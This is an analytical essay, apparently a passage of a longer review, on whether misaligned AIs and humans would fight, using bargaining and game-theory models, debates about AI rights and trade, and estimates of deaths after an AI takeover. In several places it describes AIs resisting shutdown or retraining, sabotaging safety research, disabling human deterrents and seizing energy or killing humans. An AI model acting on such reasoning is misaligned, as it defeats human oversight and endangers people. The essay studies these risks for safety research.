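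The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people use focal points, which are solutions that stand out to everyone, to settle on one outcome. If you ask people to name the same positive number without talking to each other, many choose 1. Enemies can likewise stop at a river, a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons without signing an agreement.

Many of these conventions depend on the two sides having similar things to lose. One country spares another's cities partly to protect its own. AIs might have no civilians. The computers they run on may be inside human cities, so any attack on them would also endanger people nearby. Goldstein concludes that a war between humans and AIs might become total even if both sides wanted to limit it.

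If this argument is right, any war would be more dangerous, but it gives no additional reason for one to start. It also understates what humans and AIs would have in common. AIs would need power stations, chip factories and data centres, so each side could spare the other's most valuable places. Goldstein himself suggests matching each human city with a cluster of computers, an idea he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who wanted nuclear powers to publish "price lists" for attacks on cities. Today's AI models also learn from human writing, so an AI trained this way could identify civilians and the customary limits of war, though it might not respect those limits.

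### Could rights for AIs keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law makes conflict more likely because it treats an AI as the property of the company that built it. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, and the company could replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, the company has good reason to switch the first AI off. That AI then has a reason to resist, and if it does, the police and the government will side with the company. Each side also has a reason to make its victory permanent, because an opponent that is only partly defeated may strike back.

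One model of the conflict is a game in which humans and an AI each either attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking includes switching an AI off or retraining it, which companies already do all the time.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore its dominant strategy, meaning that it does better by attacking no matter what humans do. The same is true for humans. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

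The game makes violence look more likely than the bargaining model does because it gives a large advantage to whoever attacks an unprepared opponent. Such an advantage can close the bargaining range in that model too. Suppose the pot is worth 1, war destroys a fifth of it, and whoever strikes first wins seven times in ten. Each side can then expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from a surprise attack, and no division of the pot gives both sides at least 0.56.

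It is uncertain whether a surprise attack would give humans or AIs so large an advantage. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation, including the more hopeful stag hunt. They choose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these problems to solve. That makes it a good test of a remedy but weak evidence that we should expect war without one.

Threatening to punish the AI won't help, because it already expects humans to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that giving AIs a right not to be deleted would be enough. In one version of their game, an AI with this right gets 1,500 by obeying humans who exploit it, and humans get 3,500. This is stable because the AI would get only 1,000 by attacking. But if a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to share, since the AI would need more than 1,000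 to obey and humans would need more than 3,000 to keep exploiting it instead of ignoring it. Humans also lose something by respecting such a right, and it doesn't give them more to share, so an AI would have reason to doubt that they would keep respecting it.

Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Corporations, which aren't human either, already have these rights. A human and an AI couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. But they could make small contracts. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for time on a company's computers, and if either side cheated, the other could sue.

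In the model, each side gains 3 from every such exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained 5,001, which is more than it could have got from a surprise attack. An AI that expects humans to keep trading therefore does best by trading too. The AI needs property rights so that its owner can't take what it has earned, and the right to sue so that people can't destroy it without legal consequences.

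Contracts make peace possible but don't guarantee it. The result is another stag hunt, so a side that expects an attack should still attack first. Salib and Goldstein think we should grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak. Humans could make weak AIs work for nothing, so granting them rights would mean giving up free labor, which would make it a believable sign that we intend to cooperate.

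There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less conflict between Hindus and Muslims today in Indian cities where the two groups historically traded with each other. In another study, researchers gave some Israelis a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares, which made them more likely to vote for peace. But people in these studies were trading with other people, who had similar needs and were not about to stop being useful.

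### How much would trade with humans be worth to an AI?

The figure of 1,667 exchanges depends on both sides valuing later gains as much as immediate ones. If they valued later gains less, trade would generally need more exchanges to win, as Salib and Goldstein write in a note, but sometimes no number would be enough. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 in total, well below 5,000. The same is true if there is a one in a thousand chance after each exchange that trading will end for good.

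The numbers are arbitrary, but they illustrate a real problem. An AI has little reason to wait for the long-term benefits of trade if it expects its maker to replace it next year. The right to make contracts would therefore need to come with some security against replacement. The model also assumes that the value of an attack stays at 5,000 while trade makes both sides richer. That's doubtful, because a wealthier humanity would have more to take, even though it would also be a better customer.

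Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still have something to sell to an AI that does everything better than they do, because of comparative advantage. They give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of work. Betty, an accountant, needs a whole hour but charges $300, so Alice should hire her even though Alice is faster.

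In the same way, an AI that wants to discover prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers so that it can spend all its computing power on mathematics. The better it gets at mathematics, the more mathematics it gives up by doing anything else. Paying people works if the AI is short of something they don't need, such as advanced chips. If it is short of energy, which people do need, then feeding and housing its workers uses up some of that energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

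Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne expect AIs and humans to compete for energy, so this possibility is not remote. Salib and Goldstein reply that a very capable AI might build fusion reactors and again be short of chips rather than energy. That could happen, but building the reactors would take time, and people would have to survive until then.

Comparative advantage explains why an AI could gain more by hiring people than by ignoring them, but it doesn't show that hiring them would be better than attacking. To decide whether to attack, the AI would also have to consider what it could do with the land and power stations that people use.

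### Could rights make the danger worse?

Giving an AI rights in order to prevent a war could instead cause one, because an AI that can earn money can buy computers, influence and weapons. In the two-round example, suppose that without rights the AI would grow slowly, and humans would still have a 0.3 chance of winning a war in the second round. Peace would be worth up to 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.24 to them, more than the 1.12 they would get by attacking now. If rights let the AI grow faster, so that humans' later chance fell to 0.1, peace would be worth at most 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.08, and they would attack.

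But trade also makes the pot larger. If trade doubled the second pot, humans could expect 0.16 from it, and peace would be worth 1.16 to them, which would be enough to stop them from attacking. So in this example the outcome depends on whether trade enriches humans fast enough to make up for their loss of power.

Salib and Goldstein recognise the danger, and would deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They would also make the other rights conditional on duties, such as recording what an AI uses its computing power for. Letting AIs own property would give courts something to threaten them with, but courts could take it only from AIs weaker than the state that enforces court orders.

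Salib and Goldstein also argue that if giving AIs rights makes a difference, the worst it could do is delay a war that would otherwise have come immediately. This relies on their assumption that war is practically certain without rights. If developers could keep such an AI under control for many years, rights might create a danger that would not otherwise exist. Even if war were certain, a delay could be disastrous, since humans might win an early war but have no chance in a later one. Salib and Goldstein admit this, so their argument depends heavily on their limits on AI self-improvement.

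The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio objects more directly, warning that giving AIs rights "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down". *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose* quotes this warning and replies that human rights law constantly balances one group's rights against another's, so nobody's rights have to be absolute. Salib and Goldstein similarly expect that if AIs attempted a takeover, people would quickly unite against them, whatever the law said.

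That may reassure humans, but it gives AIs a reason to doubt that their rights are secure. After a serious scare, people might not take much care to revoke rights only from the AIs that had attacked them. An AI that had kept every contract might therefore expect to lose everything because of what another AI had done.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* considers a more modest approach, making individual deals with AIs that still depend on us. For example, developers might promise a retired AI some resources in the distant future if it reveals how its copies secretly sabotaged safety research. An AI with no better option might accept. But both sides must gain from the deal and the promise must be credible, and a weakness in any condition makes success less likely. If a deal needed four things to go right and each had an independent 70% chance, it would succeed only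 about 24% of the time. *Agenda*, a proposal for making such deals easier, points out that we don't yet have the institutions for them.

*Consider granting AIs freedom* goes much further and suggests giving AIs the autonomy they ask for, with the long-term aim of giving them many of the rights adult humans have. It concedes that this looks like a risky response to signs of misalignment.

### Is trade always cheaper than war?

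Matthew Barnett is more optimistic about trade than Goldstein is. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a post recommending the article of the same name, Barnett (2024) argues that war is usually more expensive, riskier and more wasteful than compromise, as long as both sides are rational, well informed and able to negotiate. This depends little on their values. For example, people buy meals from strangers peacefully, though neither side is acting out of love for the other.

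On this view, a paperclip maximizer could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. If it were brilliant, it would earn more and have no need to risk everything on a coup. Barnett points out that most people expect genetically enhanced humans, or human minds running on computers, to trade with ordinary people even after becoming much more powerful. He sees no reason why AIs should be different merely because they have other goals.

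One reply is that people may care a little about strangers, and that this helps keep the peace even when they are trading for their own benefit. Barnett answers that humans had empathy in 1500 too, when wars were more common. He thinks wealth and trade could explain the decline in war just as well. His point is fair, but it doesn't show that trade would keep the peace without any empathy, and we have no historical case to test that.

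His critics also point to ways bargaining can fail. Suppose an AI is 99% sure that it would win a war, while humans put its chance at 50%. No deal would then be acceptable to both sides unless they expected the war to destroy at least about a third of everything at stake. Even if they could agree on a deal, humans would need some assurance that the AI wouldn't take the rest once it was stronger.

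Barnett answers the second problem by arguing that AIs would have their own reasons to protect property. Newer models will make each AI obsolete one day, so it won't want to live in a society that robs the old and weak. We don't steal from pensioners, although we easily could, partly because we expect to be old ourselves. But AIs could protect obsolete AIs and still rob humans, since no AI expects to become human. Societies have often made such distinctions. After communist revolutions, for instance, governments took land from landlords but let many other people keep theirs.

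The comparison with pensioners is also more favourable than some others, such as one with chickens. Humans are far more powerful than chickens, and we don't negotiate with them. Barnett replies that animals can't sign contracts or take part in our legal system, whereas humans and AIs could share one. That difference is important, and it gives us a reason to bring AIs into our institutions while we still run them. The two sides disagree about whether AIs would keep those institutions after they no longer needed us.

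Barnett is right, however, that unequal power needn't close the bargaining range. Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy 5% of the resources at stake. The AI would accept no less than 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%, of the resources, and humans would concede up to about 99%. Both sides would prefer any division in between to fighting. An AI far stronger than us might therefore still prefer a deal, as long as war would destroy some of what it wants.

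But humans would be left with between 1% and 6%. At the population density of Bangladesh, eight billion people would need about 4% of the world's land, so the lower end of that range might not keep everyone alive. The upper end might, but we would be living on whatever the AI thought was worth giving up to avoid a fight.

Humans could improve their position by making a war more destructive. Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand", a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked. In this example, threatening to destroy 30% of the pot instead of 5% would raise the most that humans could hold out for from about 6% to about 31%. But the AI would have to believe that the system would work, and it would have a strong reason to try to disable the system before attacking. If it succeeded, and could also win without losing anything, the bargaining range would disappear.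 Salib and Goldstein don't think rights would help against an AI that strong, and they write that if it is the first kind we meet, we will die whether or not we grant it rights.

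## Would an indifferent AI bother to kill us?

That prediction assumes that an AI would kill us if it could do so at no loss to itself. A hostile AI would, but an indifferent one would do so only if it gained something, and we have very little that an overwhelmingly powerful AI could want. If an AI already has such power and no hostile final goal, our survival depends on what it would have to give up to spare us and whether it has any reason to spare us.

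### What would it gain?

In his 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares considers an AI that is indifferent to humans and all other sentient life. He argues that it would have a use for us as fuel, because living things store energy. He recalls, without having checked for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. The AI would also want the Sun's energy, and if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze. Soares also thinks it would be easier to kill people than to watch them all in case they built a rival superintelligence.

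The energy stored in the biosphere is worth very little to an AI that has the Sun. Soares puts it at about as much as the Earth receives from the Sun in ten days, which the Sun gives off in less than half a millisecond. But an indifferent AI can use both, and as Soares points out, it will burn the biosphere too if that yields more energy than it takes to collect.

Paul Christiano replied beneath the post that Soares should put numbers on his claims. Christiano guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. He thinks the AI's industry is more likely to kill us by wrecking the climate than by blocking out the Sun, and he guesses that keeping the Earth liveable would delay that industry by "more like a month than a year".

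An AI that delays loses some opportunities, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies keep moving out of reach. If those opportunities shrank steadily over ten billion years, the AI would lose about one part in 120 billion of them by waiting a month. *Quick polls on AGI doom* (2025) puts the loss lower, at about one part in a trillion.

Guarding against us would also take few resources. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources on this and have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humans. Carl Shulman, another researcher, agreed with nearly all of Christiano's comment and added that giving every human several superintelligent police officers would take few resources compared with feeding that person.

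Soares is still right about the AI he describes. If it gives our lives no weight, it has no reason to give up even a trillionth of its resources to spare us. Christiano replies that few minds are likely to be perfectly indifferent. Even a tiny preference for or against our survival will outweigh so small a loss. Soares accepts that his post doesn't address this, and that he needs a separate argument that an AI wouldn't care about us even slightly.

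### Could it leave us the sunlight?

We can work out what the Earth's sunlight would cost an AI that had enclosed the Sun. The Earth blocks a disc of light with a radius R of about 6.4 million metres. By the time sunlight gets here, it has spread over a sphere with a radius d of about 150 billion metres. The Earth's share is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that would give up a millionth of its income to keep humanity alive could pay this about 2,200 times over. It would have to leave a gap in its collectors and direct their waste heat away from us.

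Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) draws the opposite conclusion from the same fraction. The billionaire Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and the same share of his fortune is $77. He could easily afford to send you $77, but he won't, because he doesn't want to. Yudkowsky is arguing against the claim that AIs will leave the Earth alone simply because the solar system is so big. He is right that this argument fails, since being able to spare the sunlight doesn't give an AI a reason to do so.

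Arnault is an awkward example, though, because he does give money away. In the comments on the copy of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* posted to the forum LessWrong, one reader estimates that he has given about $100 million to charity. That share of his wealth is more than a million times the share of the Sun's output that the AI would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight. Others reply that he chose the causes himself and has no particular reason to choose you. Another reader suggests a closer comparison, in which you own a business that makes $77 a year. Arnault seizes it and turns it into one that makes $170 billion, and you ask him to go on paying you the $77 so that you don't starve. Most people would expect him to agree. Here you are asking to keep something you already had, as humans would be asking the AI, but the request works only on someone with at least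 a little sympathy.

*On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, which makes it very attractive as raw material for computers. An AI that took it apart would have no sunlight left to share. But Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so all humans together need only 800 gigawatts. Even if growing our food took 500 times as much energy, the total would be about a trillionth of the Sun's current output.

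### Couldn't we pay for it?

Comparative advantage, which makes it worthwhile for a lawyer to hire an accountant who is slower at accounting than she is, might seem to give us something to sell to an AI. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia is better at making both. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45.

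Freedonia saves an hour by trading with Sylvania. But if it could spend one hour taking Sylvania's fields and save three as a result, it would do better to take them. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European settlement of the Americas. Europeans could have gained by trading with the people who lived there, but the land could be worth more to them than the trade.

Trade would give the AI a reason to leave us our sunlight only if we used it to make something worth more to the AI than whatever it could make with the same sunlight. That seems very unlikely if the AI is better than us at everything. Soares adds that it could take us apart and build a better trading partner from the pieces. Horses could pull a cart just as well after the car was invented, but their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them, and their numbers collapsed. He thinks the remaining horses are here because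 people like having them around.

One critic in the comments objects that Yudkowsky never shows that an AI would lose less by taking our resources than by trading for them. The objection is fair for AIs in general, and Barnett's case for trade rests on the heavy losses war brings. But it doesn't apply to an AI with overwhelming power, which can take what it wants and lose almost nothing.

### Would it ever have enough?

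If an AI's goal is easy to satisfy, a billionth of its resources may be worth nothing to it. Suppose it can reach a billion galaxies and would lose one of them by sparing the Earth. The table shows how much it would have to care about us to do so under three invented goals.

| How the AI values galaxies | What the last one is worth to it | When it spares us |
|---|---|---|
| Each one counts the same | One galaxy | If it values our survival more than a galaxy |
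| Each doubling counts the same | About a 700-millionth of a doubling | If it values our survival more than that |
| A million are enough | Nothing | If it values our survival at all |

The AI with the first goal might care about us quite a lot by human standards and still kill us, because a galaxy contains about a hundred billion stars. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), expects that a slight concern for humans would often be enough to save us. A reader raised this objection in the comments on the forum version, arguing that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of his money on apples. In the same way, an AI that cares slightly about us needn't spend any of its resources on us.

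Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an AI is willing to give up a billionth of what it has, however much that is. He thinks that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth for one more galaxy. This is surely true of most people, whose objection to murder doesn't weaken as the reward grows from one star to a billion. His critics doubt that a superintelligence would share this trait, and intelligence doesn't guarantee it.

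Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect AIs to have open-ended goals. One, which Cappelen and colleagues share, is that developers would replace an AI that was harmless but useless. Another is that companies want AIs that don't give up. In a security test, OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to break into a program, but a fault had kept the program from running. o1 found a way to start the program and get the secret text from it. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that training AIs to solve hard problems makes them persistent in this way.

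The episode shows persistence, but an AI can pursue a limited goal persistently. The task required only the text, and a company can make plenty of money from an AI that works relentlessly on each job and then stops.

His better argument is that training is likely to give an AI many different goals, and just one open-ended goal would be enough to give it a use for every last bit of energy. If an AI had 100 goals and each had an independent 5% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one was would be over 99%. But Christiano finds hope in the same reasoning, because the more goals an AI has, the more likely it is that one of them involves some kindness towards us. Both could be right, since an AI might use nearly all of its resources for its open-ended goal and a billionth of them for us.

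Developers might also try to make AIs easier to satisfy. The philosopher Will MacAskill, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, recommends training them to be very risk averse and paying them for their work. Such an AI would prefer a modest but certain income to a gamble for the whole universe. Yudkowsky worries that it might not stay easy to satisfy, since even a lazy AI could find it convenient to build a hard-working one to serve it.

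### How much of a hurry would it be in?

A month's delay matters little only to a patient AI. If an AI valued each year's results 10% less than the year before's, a month's delay would lose it about 0.9% of everything it hoped to gain, roughly a billion times more than in the ten-billion-year calculation. It would then have to care about us more than slightly to accept the delay. But Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI also has less to gain from a takeover that takes years and is more likely to accept a deal.

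Competition could give even a patient AI a reason to hurry. Suppose two AIs are equally strong, each doubles its industry every month, and they will eventually divide the universe in proportion to their size. If one waits a month to keep the Earth liveable, it ends up half as large as its rival, and its share falls from a half to a third, even though the delay barely reduces the total they have to divide. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

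The two AIs could avoid the problem by agreeing to wait. Whether they would bother again depends on whether either cares about us. Another reader of Soares's post points out that AIs good at making agreements might also agree to divide the Earth between them.

Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. But an AI in that position would also lose the least by sparing us, so his pessimism depends almost entirely on his view that the AI wouldn't care about us in a way that helped us.

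### Would it care about us at all?

*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) collects the main exchange between Christiano and Soares on this question. Christiano argues that humans care a little about what weaker creatures want, and would spend well over a millionth of their resources on satisfying those wants. An AI would need to spend only about a trillionth of its resources to spare us (a trillionth of humanity's annual income is around $100). He finds it strange to be confident that AIs will be at least a million times less kind than the one intelligent species we know.

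Soares could reply that human kindness is a product of our peculiar evolution, which AIs don't share. But Christiano points out that AIs have a peculiar history of their own, much of which seems to favour kindness. Developers train them to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward them for being helpful. He concedes that evolution stopped shaping us while we were still fairly stupid, whereas developers will go on training AIs as they become more intelligent. If kindness is a handicap in that training, it may eventually disappear.

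Soares mostly disputes the idea that a little kindness from an AI would be good for us. An AI could satisfy our preferences by granting wishes, and perhaps only the most careful people would survive what they wished for. It could try to give babies what they want and never let them grow up. People who decided to preserve nature might still change it greatly, for example to stop wild animals from suffering, and an AI that liked humans might similarly replace us with something it liked better. Soares argues that there are so many ways to care about weaker creatures that an AI is unlikely to hit on one that leaves us alive and well. He isn't sure his confidence in this is above 90%. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a supplement to their book, he and Yudkowsky add that an AI isn't 95% nice just because it acts nicely 95% of the time.

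Soares is right that "cares about humans" covers many outcomes no human would choose. But an AI trained on human writing would know that people don't want to die or be replaced, and respecting that wish is a simpler form of kindness than working out what would be best for us. His argument applies better to an AI that wants to improve us than to one that would slightly prefer not to kill us.

### Does takeover mean extinction?

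Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people nearer 50% than 99%. Greenblatt, who also commented on Soares's post, first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered it to about 20%. In his 2025 notes he guesses that half of all people would die on average, and that the chance of literal extinction is about 25%. He divides the risk of extinction roughly as follows:

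| Cause | Chance of extinction, given a takeover |
|---|---|
| The AI's industrial expansion | 15% |
| The takeover itself | 5% |
| An AI that actively wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% |

On these figures, about five-sixths of the risk of extinction comes from AIs that don't particularly want us dead.

Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. The largest entry depends heavily on one guess. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight reason to keep humans alive, and about an 85% chance that such a reason would be enough. Multiplying the two gives a 72% chance that the AI's industry would spare most of us, which he raises slightly because the AI might not want to expand quickly. One reader followed the same reasoning but put the chance of a slight concern at only 10 to 15%. At 12%, the same calculation gives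 about a 90% chance that industry would kill most people. Most of this reader's remaining hope was that aliens might one day reward the AI for having kept us alive.

Some deaths could come earlier, while the AI was still fighting for power. An AI only a little more capable than humanity would still be vulnerable to missiles, sabotage and rival AIs. One of Greenblatt's readers argues that once there were enough robots to manage without us, releasing a deadly virus would make the rest of the AI's plan much simpler. Greenblatt answers that coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that mass killing could provoke a dangerous response from the survivors, whereas the AI could just keep gathering power. His readers object that the leaders of a coup usually want people to rule over. The objection is strong but applies mainly to an AI that no longer needs human workers or allies.

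In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. He thinks people would resist if an AI's factories were making the planet unliveable, so an AI could kill billions of them by accident only if it had already disarmed everyone. It would also have to care enough about people to disarm them without killing them, but too little to mind killing them afterwards.

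More recent estimates usually leave out the step from takeover to extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. If takeover were the only route to extinction, a 10% risk would imply a 40% chance of takeover on Greenblatt's figures, but only a 10% chance if takeover were certain to kill us all.

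An AI could also keep us alive without leaving us the Earth. Greenblatt points out that an AI that cared about us only slightly might still boil the oceans while keeping people in a shelter. Scanning their brains and running them as software would take even fewer resources. *Quick polls on AGI doom* describes milder possibilities, such as an AI that takes control without bloodshed, prevents people from settling space or building a rival, and rapidly makes everyone better off. About 80% of the 21 people who answered did not count disempowerment as doom. That is a tiny sample of forum readers, but it shows that two people could easily give the same probability of doom and mean different things by it.

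Permanently losing control to AI would be an existential catastrophe even if people lived comfortably afterward. Christiano agrees that handing the world to AI would probably be a serious and irreversible mistake even if billions of people didn't die. Shulman thinks it still matters whether people survive, because most care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He warned that it would be deceptive to tell people they will almost certainly die if you actually expect them to live on with a tiny share of the universe. Soares replied that he does expect them to die.

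## What would a hostile final goal add, and where could one come from?

Soares expects people to die because an AI would give their lives no weight. An AI could also give them negative weight. Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could want people to suffer just as it could want paperclips. But a hostile goal has to be about people, unlike a goal such as calculating pi, so an AI is unlikely to get one by chance.

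### How would a hostile AI behave differently?

A hostile AI would give up resources to harm us. In the toy model, it did so even when it had no use for what it took, but there was a limit to how much it would give up. An overwhelmingly powerful AI would rarely reach that limit, since killing us would use up almost none of its resources. Even slight ill will could be enough to make such an AI kill us, if slight kindness could be enough to make it spare us.

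Hostility also makes survivors less safe. An AI that wants humanity destroyed would search for a few thousand people on a remote island, while an indifferent AI that has taken the land it needs has no reason to pursue them unless they threaten it.

Peace becomes harder to arrange too. If war would destroy a share d of the resources, and the AI counts each unit in human hands as a loss of a units, the bargaining range shrinks from d to

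d / (1 + a)

With d = 0.2, it is only 0.04 wide when a = 4. Smaller honest mistakes can also prevent a deal. When a = 0.5, a deal becomes impossible if the AI's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the humans' estimate by more than about 17 percentage points, instead of 25.

On this formula, hostility on one side never quite closes the range, but hostility on both sides can. If humans count each unit in the AI's hands as a loss of b units, the width is

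d(1 − ab) / ((1 + a)(1 + b))

This reaches zero when a and b are both 1, meaning each side dislikes the other getting a unit as much as it likes getting one itself. Each side then cares only about how far ahead it is, and no division leaves both better off than war would. So if people came to hate AIs, their hatred could help cause a war that the AIs' hostility alone would not.

Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, describes the extreme case of pure spite, in which an agent tries to minimise whatever another agent wants, so no settlement is better for both sides than conflict. He considers such extremes "prima facie quite unlikely" and worries more about milder spite, which makes the other causes of war more likely to lead to war. Even a mildly hostile AI would never be content with a deal, and only the losses from fighting would deter it.

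How a hostile AI treated people would depend on what it wanted. An AI that wanted to dominate people or make them suffer might keep them alive, because it would need subjects or victims. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, argues in its *Model Persona Research Agenda* that powerful AIs with traits like sadism could cause an outcome much worse than the destruction of everything valuable. The group would prefer a misaligned AI to be indifferent rather than malicious.

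However, an AI could be deliberately cruel without having a hostile final goal. It might threaten to torture people to win concessions from others who care about them, and sometimes carry out the threat to make the next one credible. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* therefore lists a tendency to make large threats separately from spite.

### How many routes to extinction involve an intent to kill?

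*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans into five categories, based on whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. The categories cover every possible case, and the paper gives a story for each.

| Who intends to kill | How almost everyone dies | What the killers are after |
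|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines cover farmland with solar panels, and people starve | More profitable use of the land |
| States | Automated drone fleets answer each crossing of a red line with a larger attack | Defending territory and looking tough |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine | Protecting its staff and gaining something to bargain with |
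| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse an attack in simulated worlds, then carry it out | The death of everyone, for various reasons |
| AI | AIs that run the economy harvest living things, including people | Building materials and fuel |

Four of the five categories involve an intent to kill, which is much less than a hostile final goal, and only the terrorists set out to destroy humanity. Critch and Tsimerman borrow a legal doctrine under which someone who means to kill one person and accidentally kills a crowd has murdered them all. So if a state attacks its enemy and everyone dies, the state counts as having intended all the deaths, even if it would be horrified by them.

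The AI story contains surprisingly little malice. A social media AI, trained to imitate people, has picked up a humanlike desire to survive. It steals a more capable system and uses it to take over the internet, and a war follows. The AIs then keep the surviving humans comfortable until the economy can run without them, and finally kill them all for their carbon.

The boundary between intended and unintended killing isn't sharp. In the unintentional story, some people rebel as their food runs out, and the machines kill them as pests. The taxonomy contains no probabilities, so we can't infer that four-fifths of the risk involves intent. But it does show that someone may intend to kill people, even everyone, without valuing their deaths.

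### Could people give an AI a destructive aim?

Some of the terrorists in that taxonomy want to punish humanity for genocide or environmental damage, and some see killing everyone as the greatest possible display of power. These people want harm or domination for its own sake. Others want to end human suffering or clear the way for AIs without our flaws, so for them the killing is a means.

An AI that helped such people need not share any of these aims. If its final goal were to do as it was told, it would kill out of obedience and stop if its users changed their minds. But if they trained the aim into it, the AI would have a hostile goal of its own, which it could keep after they died. It would then have the usual reason to resist anyone who tried to change its goal. Deliberate training is the most direct way for an AI to get a hostile final goal, because it doesn't rely on training going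 wrong. But it requires people who have such a goal and can train an AI powerful enough to achieve it.

Most dangerous uses of AI have more ordinary motives. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin studies catastrophes caused by human decisions rather than by AIs that defy their operators. He considers war the biggest threat, because new weapons have long made wars worse and AI could speed up weapons development. He finds global totalitarianism less plausible. In the scenario closest to hostility for its own sake, highly effective propaganda permanently converts people to ideologies that glorify suffering.

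Martin says he bases his ratings on intuition. He also draws on a 2019 survey in which researchers divided the risk among several scenarios. By the medians, about 40% of the probability went to war, misuse and scenarios the survey didn't list. Median confidence in these estimates was 2 out of 7, so the figure is mainly evidence that experts took these scenarios seriously.

### Could training make an AI spiteful?

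An AI might become hostile without anybody intending it. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants, as an end in itself, to keep others from getting what they want. Its spite might be directed at everyone, at one group, or only at those it believes have wronged it. An AI that punishes cheaters purely to discourage cheating isn't spiteful, because it would stop if punishment didn't work.

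A hostile final goal could come from competition during training. Suppose developers set AIs against each other and keep whichever scores higher. An AI with 10 points faces a rival with 12, and it can either earn another point or give up a point to make its rival lose 4. It would still lose 11 to 12 if it earned the point, but it would win 9 to 8 by sabotaging its rival. An AI that goes through many contests like this could come to value its rivals' losses for their own sake. The developers could avoid the problem by rewarding each AI for its own score, since the AI would then do better to earn the point and finish with 11 than to sabotage its rival and finish with 9.

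Spite can also be useful if others know about it. People tend to give way to someone who will fight over a trifle, even at a loss, so a vengeful AI might do well in training while rarely taking revenge. But if the others always give in, the AI never carries out its worst threats, so training can't correct punishments that are far too harsh.

An AI could also learn spite from us. Macé and colleagues note that few people want to harm everybody, but that the desire to punish wrongdoers is found everywhere, and people often take revenge in ways that make little sense as deterrence. An AI trained to imitate people might copy this, and might copy other bad traits with it, since most of the dark traits that *What is malevolence?* discusses, including sadism and vengefulness, tend to go together in humans. Training can bring out hostile talk that nobody asked for. *Training large language models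 on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to write insecure code could claim that AI should enslave humans.

A separate question is whether ordinary training would give an AI a lasting preference for other people's losses, and Taylor describes experiments designed to help answer it. In one, researchers train a model to be spiteful in simple games, then test whether it is also spiteful in other settings. In another, they train it to act for a spiteful user, then test whether it is spiteful without being asked. The second is particularly useful because it could show whether an AI that carries out hostile orders becomes hostile itself.

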